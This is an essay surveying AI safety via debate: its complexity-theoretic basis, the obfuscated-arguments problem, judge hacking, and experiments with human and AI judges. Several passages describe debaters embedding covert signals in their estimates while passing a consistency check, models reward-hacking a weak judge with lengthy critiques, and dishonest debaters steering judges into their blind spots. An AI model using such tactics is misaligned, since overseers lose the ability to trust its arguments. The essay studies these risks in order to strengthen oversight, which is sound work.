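Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali was better than Alaska. A full comparison would include every beach, price and weather forecast, and every reply to every reply. The debate follows only one line of argument, but each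 debater picks the most damaging reply available, so the outcome is evidence about the arguments they didn't make.

Counting prime numbers shows how much this can help a weak judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob picks the second. Alice splits that range in the same way, and Bob again picks the part with the false count. After about seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, say 91, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13 and rules for Bob, without having to count the primes herself.

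Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, to work out how much a judge could gain. They replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can settle only the problems in a class called P. If an AI offers a solution x for H to check, H can settle problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If a second AI can then reply with a statement y, the first AI can win whenever

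∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some x that H accepts whatever y the opponent chooses. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes optimal play, so each side always finds its best statement.

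An honest debater might need unlimited computing power to play that well. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments also stays fixed however long the computation is. If an AI drafted a long legal contract, a person might have to judge only a few sentences of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for PSPACE problems, the number of transcript bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

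### The ruling on the last point

The judge could settle the argument about 91 because she and both debaters meant the same thing by "prime". The theorems assume that the judge can always settle arguments this way. In the later theorems, she consults an "oracle", a black box that stands for human judgment, and the correct answer is whatever a long enough series of those judgments would lead to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to reasoning that careful and perhaps very extensive human analysis could have judged correct. Debate lets people apply their existing standards to much larger questions, but it doesn't improve those standards.

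Suppose a chemist in 1770 asked two AIs how many substances on a list were elements. Alice truthfully includes mercury and Bob leaves it out. They divide the list, as they did with the primes, until only mercury is in dispute. The chemist has learned that every metal is an earth combined with phlogiston, so he rules that mercury is a compound. Alice loses even though she told the truth and nobody broke a rule or miscounted.

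The same thing could happen to the safety team. Suppose the assistant is right that AI systems have no goals, only learned routines that features of the situation trigger. The team holds a debate on whether a particular system has a goal that its instructions don't control. Alice correctly says no, and Bob says yes. Bob points out that the system has preserved its activity logs in hundreds of tasks, whatever its instructions were. Alice answers that several unrelated routines happen to have this effect. Bob then picks one task in which the team told the system to empty a disk, and it first copied the logs elsewhere. He says it copied them in order to keep them.

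The debaters now agree about every command the system ran and disagree only about whether it copied the logs "in order to" keep them. In the judge's experience, anything that moves a file to safety before emptying a disk is trying to keep the file. She rules for Bob, which is correct by her own concept of a goal, and the team keeps using a score that measures nothing.

Alice could propose renaming the log file and predict that the system will then let it be erased, because the routine responds to the name. If the team tries this and she is right, Bob can reply that the system still wanted to keep its logs but didn't recognise them, much as someone might walk past a friend in disguise. His reply makes sense to a judge who thinks in terms of goals. To answer it, Alice would have to argue about more than this one file and explain why "wanting" and "recognising" belong to the same mistaken framework.

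A change in the meaning of "goal" could also help a liar. Suppose the assistant is wrong and the system does have a goal, spread across many of its parts. Alice, now the dishonest debater, could steer the argument towards whether any single part stores a description of the outcome, though no part does. If the judge has gradually come to think that having a goal means storing such a description in one part, she will rule that the system has no goal.

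Something similar has already misled AI judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes an analysis of twelve debates in which the strongest judge model chose the wrong answer to a question about a common misconception. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater persuaded the judge to accept a reading that supported the false answer. Those questions were already ambiguous, but a new framework can introduce ambiguity into a question that had seemed clear.

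Irving and colleagues recognised a danger of this kind in 2018. Because a debate follows only one path, it may rely on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They suggested that this would matter little above some threshold of judging ability, and said that only experiments could show whether people were above it. They also wanted judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that a question can't yet be answered, because they thought an honest admission of ignorance would be fine but successful lies could be disastrous.

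### Can every concept be explained in small steps?

A judge can rule correctly without understanding every word. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Someone who has never met these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique. But Irving and colleagues warned that people often reason with concepts they can't reduce to rules like these. A debater who needs such a concept must first convince the judge that it is sound, which might be impossible.

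A critic of debate raised this problem online with a story about an inventor whose box supposedly makes electricity forever. The inventor's opponent tells her boss, who is the judge, that perpetual motion is impossible. The boss doesn't know the physics and is impressed when the inventor plugs something into the box and it works. A researcher who works on debate suggested splitting the opponent's case into claims: energy is never created, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no endless source of it. The inventor would have to deny at least one of these, and the two sides would argue about that claim until they reached something concrete the boss could check. The boss would never have to understand the other claims. The critic asked what would happen if the boss wanted to know what energy was and nobody could explain it to him.

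The researcher replied that debate that works at any scale depends on the universality assumption that a judge can understand any concept the debaters use, given enough time and explanation. The researcher was not very worried in practice that this might be false. Developers could try to keep the gap between judges and debaters small by having AIs they already trusted help oversee slightly stronger ones. The critic thought that gaps as large as the one in the story already existed between people.

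Kuhn thought that even a patient translator could convey only part of a rival view, so the universality assumption goes further than he did. Words that people have to learn together, such as "phlogiston", "principle" and "element", are hard to explain in small steps, because each explanation uses another word that the judge doesn't yet understand.

People do learn such groups of words, though, and the universality assumption may be true if "explaining" includes teaching. A judge who works through several hundred examples might come to understand "trigger" as well as the assistant does. But the debaters would choose the examples, and by the end she might find it natural to think in triggers whether or not the framework was sound. The assumption is only that she can learn good concepts, so it doesn't guarantee that she would reject a bad one.

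### Flaws that nobody can find

Splitting an argument into small claims helps only if the honest debater knows which claim to attack. Elizabeth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater could exploit this. Suppose Alice gives a thousand-step argument with one wrong step. Bob knows the conclusion is false but can't find the wrong step. If he picks a step at random, he will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

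Brown-Cohen and two colleagues (2025) proposed prover-estimator debate as a way round it. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then chooses one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Bob might give each of the thousand steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, there is about a 37 per cent chance that all the steps are right, so he can doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw. Alice can't easily show that any one estimate is wrong if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

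The protocol works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates don't overturn it. Irving has added in online comments that Alice must know how to answer her own claims correctly and Bob must know what she knows, for example because both are the same model.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains stability using a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the claim is false but Alice says that 66 papers support it, at least 17 of those must not. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 do, a single paper that doesn't support the claim is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob may have to check all 50. In the paper's new protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile. An honest debater can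 then win on every question, rather than only on average, using the same strategy whatever the opponent does.

This rule might not suit a new framework. The evidence for phlogiston and oxygen was closely balanced for a while, so an honest case for oxygen might have been too fragile to win. The honest debater could have argued only that it was too early to decide. That would have been reasonable but of little use to anyone who had to choose between the two theories.

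The protocols also assume that the two sides agree from the start on how the smaller claims combine to settle the larger one. Li and colleagues describe the combining step as a simple procedure, such as a majority vote. In a dispute between frameworks, the two sides may disagree about that step. Lavoisier and Priestley could have agreed about every experiment and still disagreed about whether a theory must explain why metals are alike.

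A person still rules on the last point in these protocols, and the theorems still treat her answer as the output of a black box. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgment this way can beat theirs by more than a constant factor on the problems theirs covers. They conclude that further progress will require dropping the black-box assumption. For a dispute about frameworks, that would mean modelling how a judge's concepts affect her answers.

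### When the judge's errors form a pattern

If a judge makes occasional random mistakes, the developer can repeat the debate or ask several judges. This works less well if she makes the same mistake every time. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) presents an analysis in which debaters exploit such errors by steering their arguments towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris and his colleagues Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call this "judge hacking". He suggests using a jury, but notes that this can make matters worse if the jurors share a bias.

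A judge's average accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how safe it is to rely on her. Suppose she would rule correctly on 99 of every 100 points that a debate might reach. A dishonest debater needs only to steer the debate to one of the remaining points, and an honest opponent may not be able to prevent this. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to test judges on the worst claims an adversary could lead them to (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Rhetoric can also sway judges. In an experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026), tactics such as jargon and padding shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

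Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looked for a protocol that tolerates some of these errors. He assumed that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim can change some of the human answers it depends on, so a claim that relies too heavily on a few of them will fail. In reply, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. This is especially hard when someone has proposed a new framework. If the team's concept of a goal is confused, their errors may be rare across all questions but very common across questions about goals. To estimate how common, they would first need to know whether the new framework was true.

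Irving has also described debate as a quick way to find out what an enormous amount of human judgment would conclude. He points out that if people are systematically biased, that conclusion may be wrong whether or not debate is used to reach it. The safety team could reason about goals for a thousand years and become ever more confident in its score, and debate might lead it to the same mistake much sooner.

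Mistaken verdicts would do more harm if developers trained AIs on them, as the original proposal intended. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that a few errors by the judge can cause a large error in what a model learns.

Some questions may also remain hard to judge no matter how finely the debaters divide them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI is to whether another is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Experts may disagree about this, but current oversight methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* explicitly lists "good human input" among the conditions for its argument, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments.

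### Winning honestly for another purpose

A debate could reach the right verdict and still affect the judge in ways nobody intended to allow. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) starts from the fact that a debater can often win with any of several true arguments, and can choose among them for a reason unrelated to the question.

They describe what such a debater is trying to maximise as

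U = Φ + λΨ.

Φ is the task objective, which here is 1 if the debater wins and 0 if it loses. Ψ is a latent objective, meaning some other effect the debater wants the debate to have, and λ is how much it cares about that effect. The debater considers only strategies that give it a high enough chance of winning, then chooses the one with the highest expected U. Ψ can affect this choice only if the strategies have different side effects, as they usually do. For example, a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe could use evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, even though nobody asked what caused the damage.

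Holland and colleagues measure one side effect precisely: how much the debate reveals about a hidden hypothesis Q that the judge was not asked to assess. If X is the question and V is everything the judge sees, the measure is

Ψ = I(Q; V | X),

the mutual information between Q and V given X. This is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing the debate reduces uncertainty about Q for someone who already knows the question. It is zero if the debate reveals nothing more about Q.

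They show that a correct answer can reveal more than was asked, using the example of a program that must find any marked entry in a long list. One half of the list contains three quarters of the marked entries, but the program isn't asked which half. It checks entries at random until it finds a marked one. Its answer is always correct, and three times out of four it comes from the half with more marked entries. If each half was equally likely to be the one with more, a single answer gives about 0.19 bits of information about which half it is. A program that chose where to look could send a message in the same way without giving a wrong answer.

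For debate itself, they studied a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a computation with T steps. At each step, Alice estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1. Bob can stop the debate and challenge an estimate, and the judge then checks it against a sample of human judgments. The protocol has to allow small errors because everyone works from samples. Alice can use this margin to signal whether the hidden hypothesis is true, by adding a small amount Δ to every estimate if it is and subtracting Δ if it isn't.

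Holland and colleagues proved that if Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is larger when the result is more sensitive to small errors, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs "yes", which is roughly an honest debater's chance. Each estimate reveals almost nothing, but there are many of them, so the total information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches some fixed share of all there is to know about the hypothesis.

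The proof guarantees substantial disclosure only in very long debates. Since d is at least 150, Δ has to be smaller than 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. An AI's computation could easily be that long, but a person couldn't read an argument of that length. A debater writing ordinary prose has much more freedom than one reporting probabilities and could probably convey far more in a few pages, but no theorem covers that case.

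To reduce the leak, Holland and colleagues propose a consistency check. Bob can also challenge Alice if the average of her last N estimates differs from human judgment by at least 1/(4d√N), even if no single estimate is far enough off to challenge. Averaging makes a steady shift in one direction easier to detect because random errors mostly cancel. For a window of W steps, they prove that if the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice wins at least 60 per cent of the time. If she steadily shifts her estimates by 1/(d√W) or more, she wins at most one in 150 debates. Making the window four times as long halves the smallest shift that this result rules out, but gives the judge more to check. They say the result limits only this way of leaking information. A debater who shifted some estimates up and others down in a regular pattern could presumably keep the average close to zero.

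Holland and colleagues measured what a debate reveals, not what the judge comes to believe, so applying their result to frameworks is an inference. Suppose the safety team holds two hundred debates on practical questions, such as whether a system will delete files without permission, and every verdict is correct. In each debate, the winner explains the system's behaviour by its triggers. After a year, the team members think about every system in terms of triggers, and the goal score has begun to seem pointless to them. Reaching correct verdicts has led them to adopt a new framework that they never voted on.

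Bob would have had little reason to object along the way. He can win a debate about deleted files by showing that the files will survive, but not by objecting to Alice's vocabulary. If he is a copy of the same model, he probably uses the same vocabulary. The framework may be true, and people pick up concepts from good teachers in much the same way. But nobody would have had to justify dropping the old concept, and nobody would have defended it.

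The consistency check would be a poor safeguard here. It penalises a debater whose estimates keep differing from human judgment in the same direction, and an honest advocate of a better framework might differ in this way because she thinks the humans are consistently wrong. An AI could also pass the check while teaching the team a false framework, as long as it agreed with them on every estimate.

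## How well have judges done in AI debates so far?

Theorems about debate assume that the judge gives mostly correct answers, however the judge reaches them. Researchers have begun to measure how often real judges do. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question the AI. The consultant typically argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

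In the first experiments to favour debate, the debaters argued about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hadn't read, and they could show her verified quotations from it. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers recalled that they hired half of New York University's debating team, and that judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 another group used AI debaters and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning.

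An opponent in these studies could help the judge just by finding the right quotation. When Google DeepMind researchers tried tasks that didn't involve a text hidden from the judge in 2024, debate no longer helped consistently. People judging a new framework may already know most of the evidence, as Priestley did, so the early successes are a poor guide to how well they would judge it.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

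In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and her colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who already hold a mistaken belief. They analysed the verdicts of 507 human judges on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that they have never managed to do so reliably. About half of the judges in the analysis chose the false statement.

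The judges then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Next, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges had instructions not to look anything up.

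Among the 92 people who judged a debate this way, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The consultant changed more minds than the debates did (34 of 80, against 23 of 92), but about equally in both directions. It also raised people's confidence more, by an average of 16 points on a scale of 100, compared with 10 points after a debate.

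The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6 per cent is still low for a choice between two options. If all 92 judges had guessed, they would have done at least that well about one time in eleven. Chance could also explain the gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy. The best evidence for debate is therefore the direction in which judges changed their minds.

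The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure, broken down by the general belief people started with. For the votes, each group of three is listed under the belief that most of its members held.

| Procedure | Started with the true belief | Started with the false belief | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 60.4 → 58.3 | 37.5 → 34.4 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
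| Debate, same question | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
| Debate, related question | 73.2 → 70.7 | 31.3 → 47.9 | 50.6 → 58.4 |
| Majority vote of three | 66.7 → 83.3 | 19.4 → 41.7 | 43.1 → 62.5 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72.2 → 86.1 | 19.4 → 44.4 | 45.8 → 65.3 |

Debate helped most among people who started out believing the false statement, though the gain in that group alone was not statistically significant. Most of them still chose the false statement after a debate.

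### Does the correction carry over to other questions?

Correcting one answer does limited good if the judge keeps the belief that led to it. Carro's team therefore had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, a judge might have to choose between two accounts of an accident in 2000: a commercial supersonic flight crashed and disrupted the market, or a test flight showed that such aircraft were impractical. A judge who had concluded from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the first account more plausible.

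Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the related question afterwards. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit transfers to related questions, because people who answered the question they had seen debated finished with almost the same score. But 58.4 per cent was not significantly better than guessing (95 per cent confidence interval: 49 to 67 per cent). The scores before and after also come from different questions, so some of the rise may be because the later questions were easier.

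All of the rise came from the 48 people who started with the false general belief. Their score rose from 31.3 to 47.9 per cent, while those who started with the true belief had scored 73.2 per cent before reading anything. If the debates had completely replaced the false belief, the first group should have roughly caught up with the second, but it closed about two-fifths of the gap. This is a rough estimate, because the groups were small and people's general and specific beliefs matched only about two-thirds of the time to begin with. The researchers didn't ask about the general belief again, so we can't tell how many people had dropped it.

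Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a change of framework, because it tests whether people revise a belief that affects many of their answers. But the belief is about a plain fact. One debater told judges that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. Anyone who accepts this has to stop believing that no such aircraft exists, but doesn't have to change what they mean by "supersonic" or "aircraft".

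Only the topic of black holes involves something like a conceptual mistake. The false statement is that nobody could ever photograph a black hole, because an object that lets no light escape would look completely black. Someone who believes this may need to rethink what a picture of a black hole would show, since it could show a dark area against glowing gas. But with 89 judges spread over ten topics, only about nine would have judged this one, far too few to show whether such a mistake is harder to correct than others.

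### Adding more judges

Combining judges' votes produced the most accurate human verdicts. Carro's team grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes afterwards, so the members never conferred. A simple majority was right 62.5 per cent of the time. Giving more weight to confident members raised this to 65.3 per cent, up from 45.8 per cent before the debates. Confident judges were right more often. Of the people who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 74 per cent of those whose final confidence was at least 75 points.

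Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the rise was not significant.

The average for voting combines groups with very different results. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86.1 per cent of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, but only 44.4 per cent of the time when most had started with the false one. The second figure is no better than the result for single judges with the false belief, so voting added nothing for these groups. That figure is more relevant to a team that needs to change its framework, because everyone on the team may start with the same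 mistaken concept.

### Rhetoric that helps either side

In Carro's debates, the judges' existing beliefs made judging difficult. Liu and colleagues studied how the debaters' style affects verdicts. They chose four detective puzzles with known culprits and had one AI accuse the culprit while another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Both AIs had the full story and were not allowed to invent evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to use one of four devices: repeating an early claim to anchor the judge's thinking, adding length, using technical language, or reasoning fallaciously. They applied each device to the correct side in some debates and to the incorrect side in others.

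Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The overall shift towards the side using a device was 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was significant alone, because each estimate is based on only a fraction of the judges, and the study can't show that one device works better than another.

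The 8.6 points measure the effect of rhetorical devices that had already worked on at least one AI model, not of rhetoric in general. Before showing a debate to people, Liu and colleagues tried it on six AI models. They kept it only if the device moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and moved none the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. But nobody had trained the debaters to persuade people or told them anything about the particular judge, and an AI that had learned from thousands of verdicts might do better.

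The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so some of this difference may come from two of the stories being harder to solve. Overall, these judges did little better than guessing between the two suspects.

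Only 30 per cent of judges could say which side had used a device, and 11 per cent could name the device. Judges who identified the side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. Noticing the device may have protected judges from it, but Liu and colleagues asked about it only after the verdict, and people may be more likely to find bias in a side they have just rejected.

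Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. This doesn't prove that telling people to look at physical evidence would help. The approach also depends on the judge knowing which evidence is physical and relevant, as everyone does in a murder mystery. A chemist who believed in phlogiston could have followed the same advice by concentrating on what he could see and smell, and still been wrong.

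### AI models as judges

Developers want to use AI judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro's team collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models on the same material, and the results were much less consistent than those from people. When assigned no belief, the stronger models usually answered correctly even without a debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

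The researchers also instructed models to adopt a true or false general belief before judging. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 per cent before the debate to 8.1 per cent after it. Reading both sides seems to have made it more committed to its assigned view. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent in the same situation. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction.

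Panels of AI judges tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who were right gave up their answer during discussion 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong adopted the right one 8.6 per cent of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from several different models did better. Minority judges who were right gave up their answer 11.1 per cent of the time, those who were wrong adopted the right one 27.8 per cent of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The judges in these mixed panels also played people of different ages and backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models.

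AI judges gain more from debate when they can check what a critic tells them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles and argue for its solution. A critic, free to agree or disagree, then gave its view, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. They compared how well the judge identified both correct and incorrect solutions with and without the critic.

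Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first speech, and later rebuttals had no measurable effect.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Because both conditions were missing in the same two pairs, and there were only five pairs in total, the study can't show whether either condition alone would be enough.

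A critic of a computer program can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input, but a critic of a framework may have nothing comparable to offer. When Alice objected in the goal debate that several unrelated routines had preserved the logs, the judge could have checked what each routine did and still not known whether together they amounted to a goal.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

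Training a model on an AI judge's verdicts often leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without doing the task well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge didn't have the correct answers, but the researchers did, so they could see when it was being fooled.

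When the judge saw only the solution, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When the same model also acted as a critic and earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as it had been at the start. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic helped more by keeping accuracy near its peak as training went on, which matters because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

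This worked only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues set limits of up to 150 words and think that, by default, the critic would probably fool the judge. They acknowledge that short critiques leave less room for nuance. That would be a much bigger problem for someone explaining a new framework, since Kuhn expected even a partial translation to need very long sentences.

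### Does it help to believe what one argues?

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, but the experiments above only compare true statements with false ones, and a debater who defends a false statement may believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from honest error. They asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, five times each. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, even after rewording, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

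The models were more persuasive to a weaker AI judge when they argued for what they believed. But another AI that compared the arguments directly rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. When the researchers described a judge whose character suggested it would disagree with the models, and let the models choose a side, they tended to choose the one they expected the judge to like.

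These questions had no agreed answers, so the advantage came from arguing for what the debater believed, whether or not it was true. An AI that sincerely believed a false framework would presumably have the same advantage over an opponent told to defend the old framework without believing in it. The tendency to pick the judge's side could also be a problem for honest debaters. An AI that knew its overseers were attached to the concept of a goal might find it easier to win by defending that concept.

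### Judging research nobody has done yet

Judging a new framework partly means predicting which line of research will be fruitful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models make that kind of judgment without a debate. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. In the final test, a model has to identify which proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs.

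The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. Almost every model, including some that led on other difficult tests, scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

The comparison may be unfair to the models, since the researchers could discuss the proposals before settling on their scores. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Using the test for judgments about frameworks also raises a problem. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time. To get reliable answers, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that someone held with strong confidence after discussion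 and that involved a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. A proposal built on a new framework would probably divide researchers, so this filter would remove many such proposals. If one remained and most researchers had failed to see its value, a model that preferred it would be scored as wrong.

### A judge who must give up a concept

None of these experiments required a judge to give up a concept to reach the right answer. The judges had to decide who committed a crime, whether a program worked or whether an aircraft existed, and the researchers' answer key used terms that everyone understood the same way. In the goal example, though, the correct answer might be that the question makes no sense as the team understands it.

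An experiment could test this in a small invented world, where the researchers know the truth because they wrote the rules. Suppose volunteers spend two hours mixing simulated dyes in pairs, and each mixture takes the colour of one of its two dyes. They learn that each dye has a "strength" and that the mixture takes the colour of the stronger one, which lets them predict about 85 per cent of the mixtures. Then they judge a debate about which of two dyes is stronger.

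In half of the simulations, strength doesn't exist. The result depends on how hidden features of the two dyes fit together, so red can beat blue and blue can beat green while green beats red. The dyes can't be ranked, and the right answer is that neither is stronger. In the other half, the dyes do have strengths, and exceptions to the ranking come from a faulty colour sensor. In each simulation, one AI defends the concept of strength and the other argues for replacing it with hidden features. The volunteers' records contain the same number of exceptions in both kinds of simulation, so the volunteers can't find the answer by counting them. But the debaters can ask for a few new mixtures. If they repeat an exceptional mixture, a sensor error will usually disappear, but a result caused by hidden features will remain.

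Other volunteers would question a single AI, to test whether an opponent helps. Another group would start with a mistaken fact, such as the wrong strength for one dye, and judge a debate about it. If debate corrected the fact but not the concept, the gains in Carro's study would be weak evidence that debate helps people judge frameworks.

The researchers would compare how often judges accept the new concept when it is right with how often they accept it when it is wrong. The first rate is not enough on its own, because a judge who accepted every new concept would get a perfect score. The researchers would need about 175 judges in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15-point difference. Afterwards, the judges would predict twenty new mixtures without anyone mentioning strength. Some might vote for the new concept but be unable to use it, like Kuhn's scientists who were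 persuaded but never converted.

People can't become as attached to a theory in two hours with simulated dyes as a chemist does in twenty years, and an AI could explain the hidden features in a few minutes. Both make the judges' task easier than judging a real change of framework. Good results would therefore be only modestly encouraging. But if judges accepted the false concept about as often as the true one even on this easier task, there would be little reason to trust their verdicts on a harder case.

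## How could an overseer test whether a change of framework followed the truth?

An overseer who has accepted an AI's framework can't tell by introspection whether the framework's truth or the AI's skill at arguing changed her mind. She needs evidence that would differ between the two cases, and six tests could supply some. A clever manipulator could get a false framework through any one of them, and a true framework could fail any one, but getting a false framework through all six would take several different tricks.

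### Results that both sides can describe

The first test is to look for the shared results that Kuhn described, which both sides can state in the same words but only the new side can explain. The weight that metals gain when roasted was nearly such a result. These results are evidence that the framework deals with something outside itself, because an advocate who had only redefined some words would have none to offer.

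An AI could pass this test by choosing which results to explain. Suppose the old framework accounts for 99 per cent of 10,000 records. An AI that has read them all can design a framework around the 100 exceptions. The overseer can make this harder by drawing records at random and asking the AI to account for each one. That would also reveal results that only the old framework explains.

Copernicus would have done badly on this test in 1543, because Ptolemy's system could match his predictions and no instrument can measure coherence. Kuhn thought that results of this kind rarely settle a dispute until very late, but he expected their number to grow if the framework stayed fruitful. An overseer therefore learns more from tracking the list of such results over time than from checking it once.

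### Predictions registered in advance

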